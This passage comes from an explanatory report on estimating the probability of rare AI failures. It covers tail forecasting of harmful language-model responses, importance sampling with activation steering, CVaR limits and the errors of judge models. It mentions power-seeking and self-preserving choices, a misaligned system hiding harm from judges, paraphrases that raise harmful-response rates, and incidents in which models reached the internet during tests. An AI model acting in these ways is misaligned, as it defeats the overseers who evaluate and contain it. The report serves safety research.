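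Gao and colleagues also prove that EVO's quantile estimate has a lower variance than ordinary quantile regression for the same number of samples. However, only costs above the threshold count as samples in the fit. With the threshold at the median and a target level that 1% of episodes exceed, their formulas give EVO about half the variance of quantile regression for equal numbers of samples, but 99% of it for equal numbers of episodes. Most of any real reduction therefore has to come from the reused data.

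### Forecasting rare responses

Language models offer a way around part of the sampling problem, because a developer can compute how likely a response is without waiting for it to appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

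ψ = −log(−log p)

If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, one of the three types in extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Extending the line multiplies −log p by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

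One set of tests used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. In most of these tests, the behaviour was the model producing one particular harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. Another set examined whether different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

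| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any harmful query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Errors are measured in powers of ten, so the average error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50. For the highest query probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Underestimates create false confidence, and the Gumbel method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

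Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They did not test their forecasts under changes in users' behaviour or against adversaries who adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate well beyond the range they checked.

Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful response to a given query. To make harmful responses more likely, they add a vector to the model's internal activations. They sample from this altered model and correct for the change by importance sampling, as in the earlier Tetris and maze experiments. They use a search to set the strength of the change, how much of the original model to mix in, and how many tokens to generate before switching back.

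One study tested language models on 313 harmful requests that contained no special wording to bypass safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

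The method needs access to the model's weights and reveals only the kinds of harm that the altered model produces. Angell and colleagues also report estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too small to confirm with their 10,000 direct samples per query.

They also used estimates from one set of queries to predict the highest risk in another. They made the two sets by randomly splitting 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into 30% and 70%. Paraphrases of the same request therefore appeared in both sets, which made the prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

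Either kind of estimate could inform a CVaR limit, but neither group trained a model with such a limit. Each training update would change the probabilities, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate. With Angell and colleagues' method, the developer would probably also have to repeat the search for a suitable altered model.

### Wrong scores, new failures and adversaries

Better sampling does not correct a bad cost function. Angell and colleagues warn that the language models they use as judges can make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could hide harmful behaviour from them. Any harm the judges miss is assigned zero cost at every ε, as it is with the learned scorers used for fine-tuning.

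False alarms also become a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, while one response in a million is harmful. About 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. With a cost of 1,000 per flag and ε = 0.01, the measured CVaR is about 10 instead of 0.1, and training mostly teaches the model to avoid the judge's mistakes. The estimate is roughly right only if the judge raises false alarms less often than the failure occurs.

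Failures that nobody has recorded are even harder to account for. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list based mostly on public reports, notes that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or did not catch. A CVaR estimate also misses unrecorded kinds of failure, because reweighting known outcomes cannot add new ones and an extreme-value fit extrapolates only from the kinds of cost already in the data.

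Adversaries can make rare failures common, and even ordinary users may do so by accident. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, far fewer than an attacker could try, without aiming to defeat the safeguards. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the worst paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 10,000, from 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in 1,000. A CVaR limit at ε = 0.01 allows for an increase of only a factor of 100.

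### Irreversible harm

Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of at least one failure in the whole deployment because, for the gravest risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". To keep that probability below 1% over a billion independent uses, the probability of failure per use must be at most one in 100 billion. Demonstrating this by direct testing would take about 300 billion episodes without a failure.

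A CVaR limit can also allow a catastrophe in exchange for fewer minor harms, because CVaR averages all the costs in the tail. Suppose a policy never fails badly, but its worst 1% of episodes have an average cost of 25, exactly at the limit. A second policy reduces this average to 15 by avoiding scratches and delays. It could then add a failure that costs one million and happens once in ten million episodes, and still meet the limit. Someone who thinks no number of avoided scratches can justify such a failure should not include both in the same cost.

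Assigning a catastrophic failure a large enough cost can, in theory, make the probability that a tail limit permits as small as anyone wants. It also forces the designer to state how bad the failure would be. But the agent still has to learn to avoid something it has probably never encountered. Taking ε to zero limits the worst possible cost, but a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some positive probability. If a catastrophic text exists, no setting of the model's weights would satisfy that limit.

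For irreversible harm, a separate limit on its probability is clearer than a very large cost, but removing the agent's ability to cause the harm is better where possible. Bot Mutiny reported that after the false police tip and similar events, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Such a block doesn't require estimating how often the model would misbehave, but someone has to check that it works. In the four hacking incidents, the testers believed that the models had no internet access.
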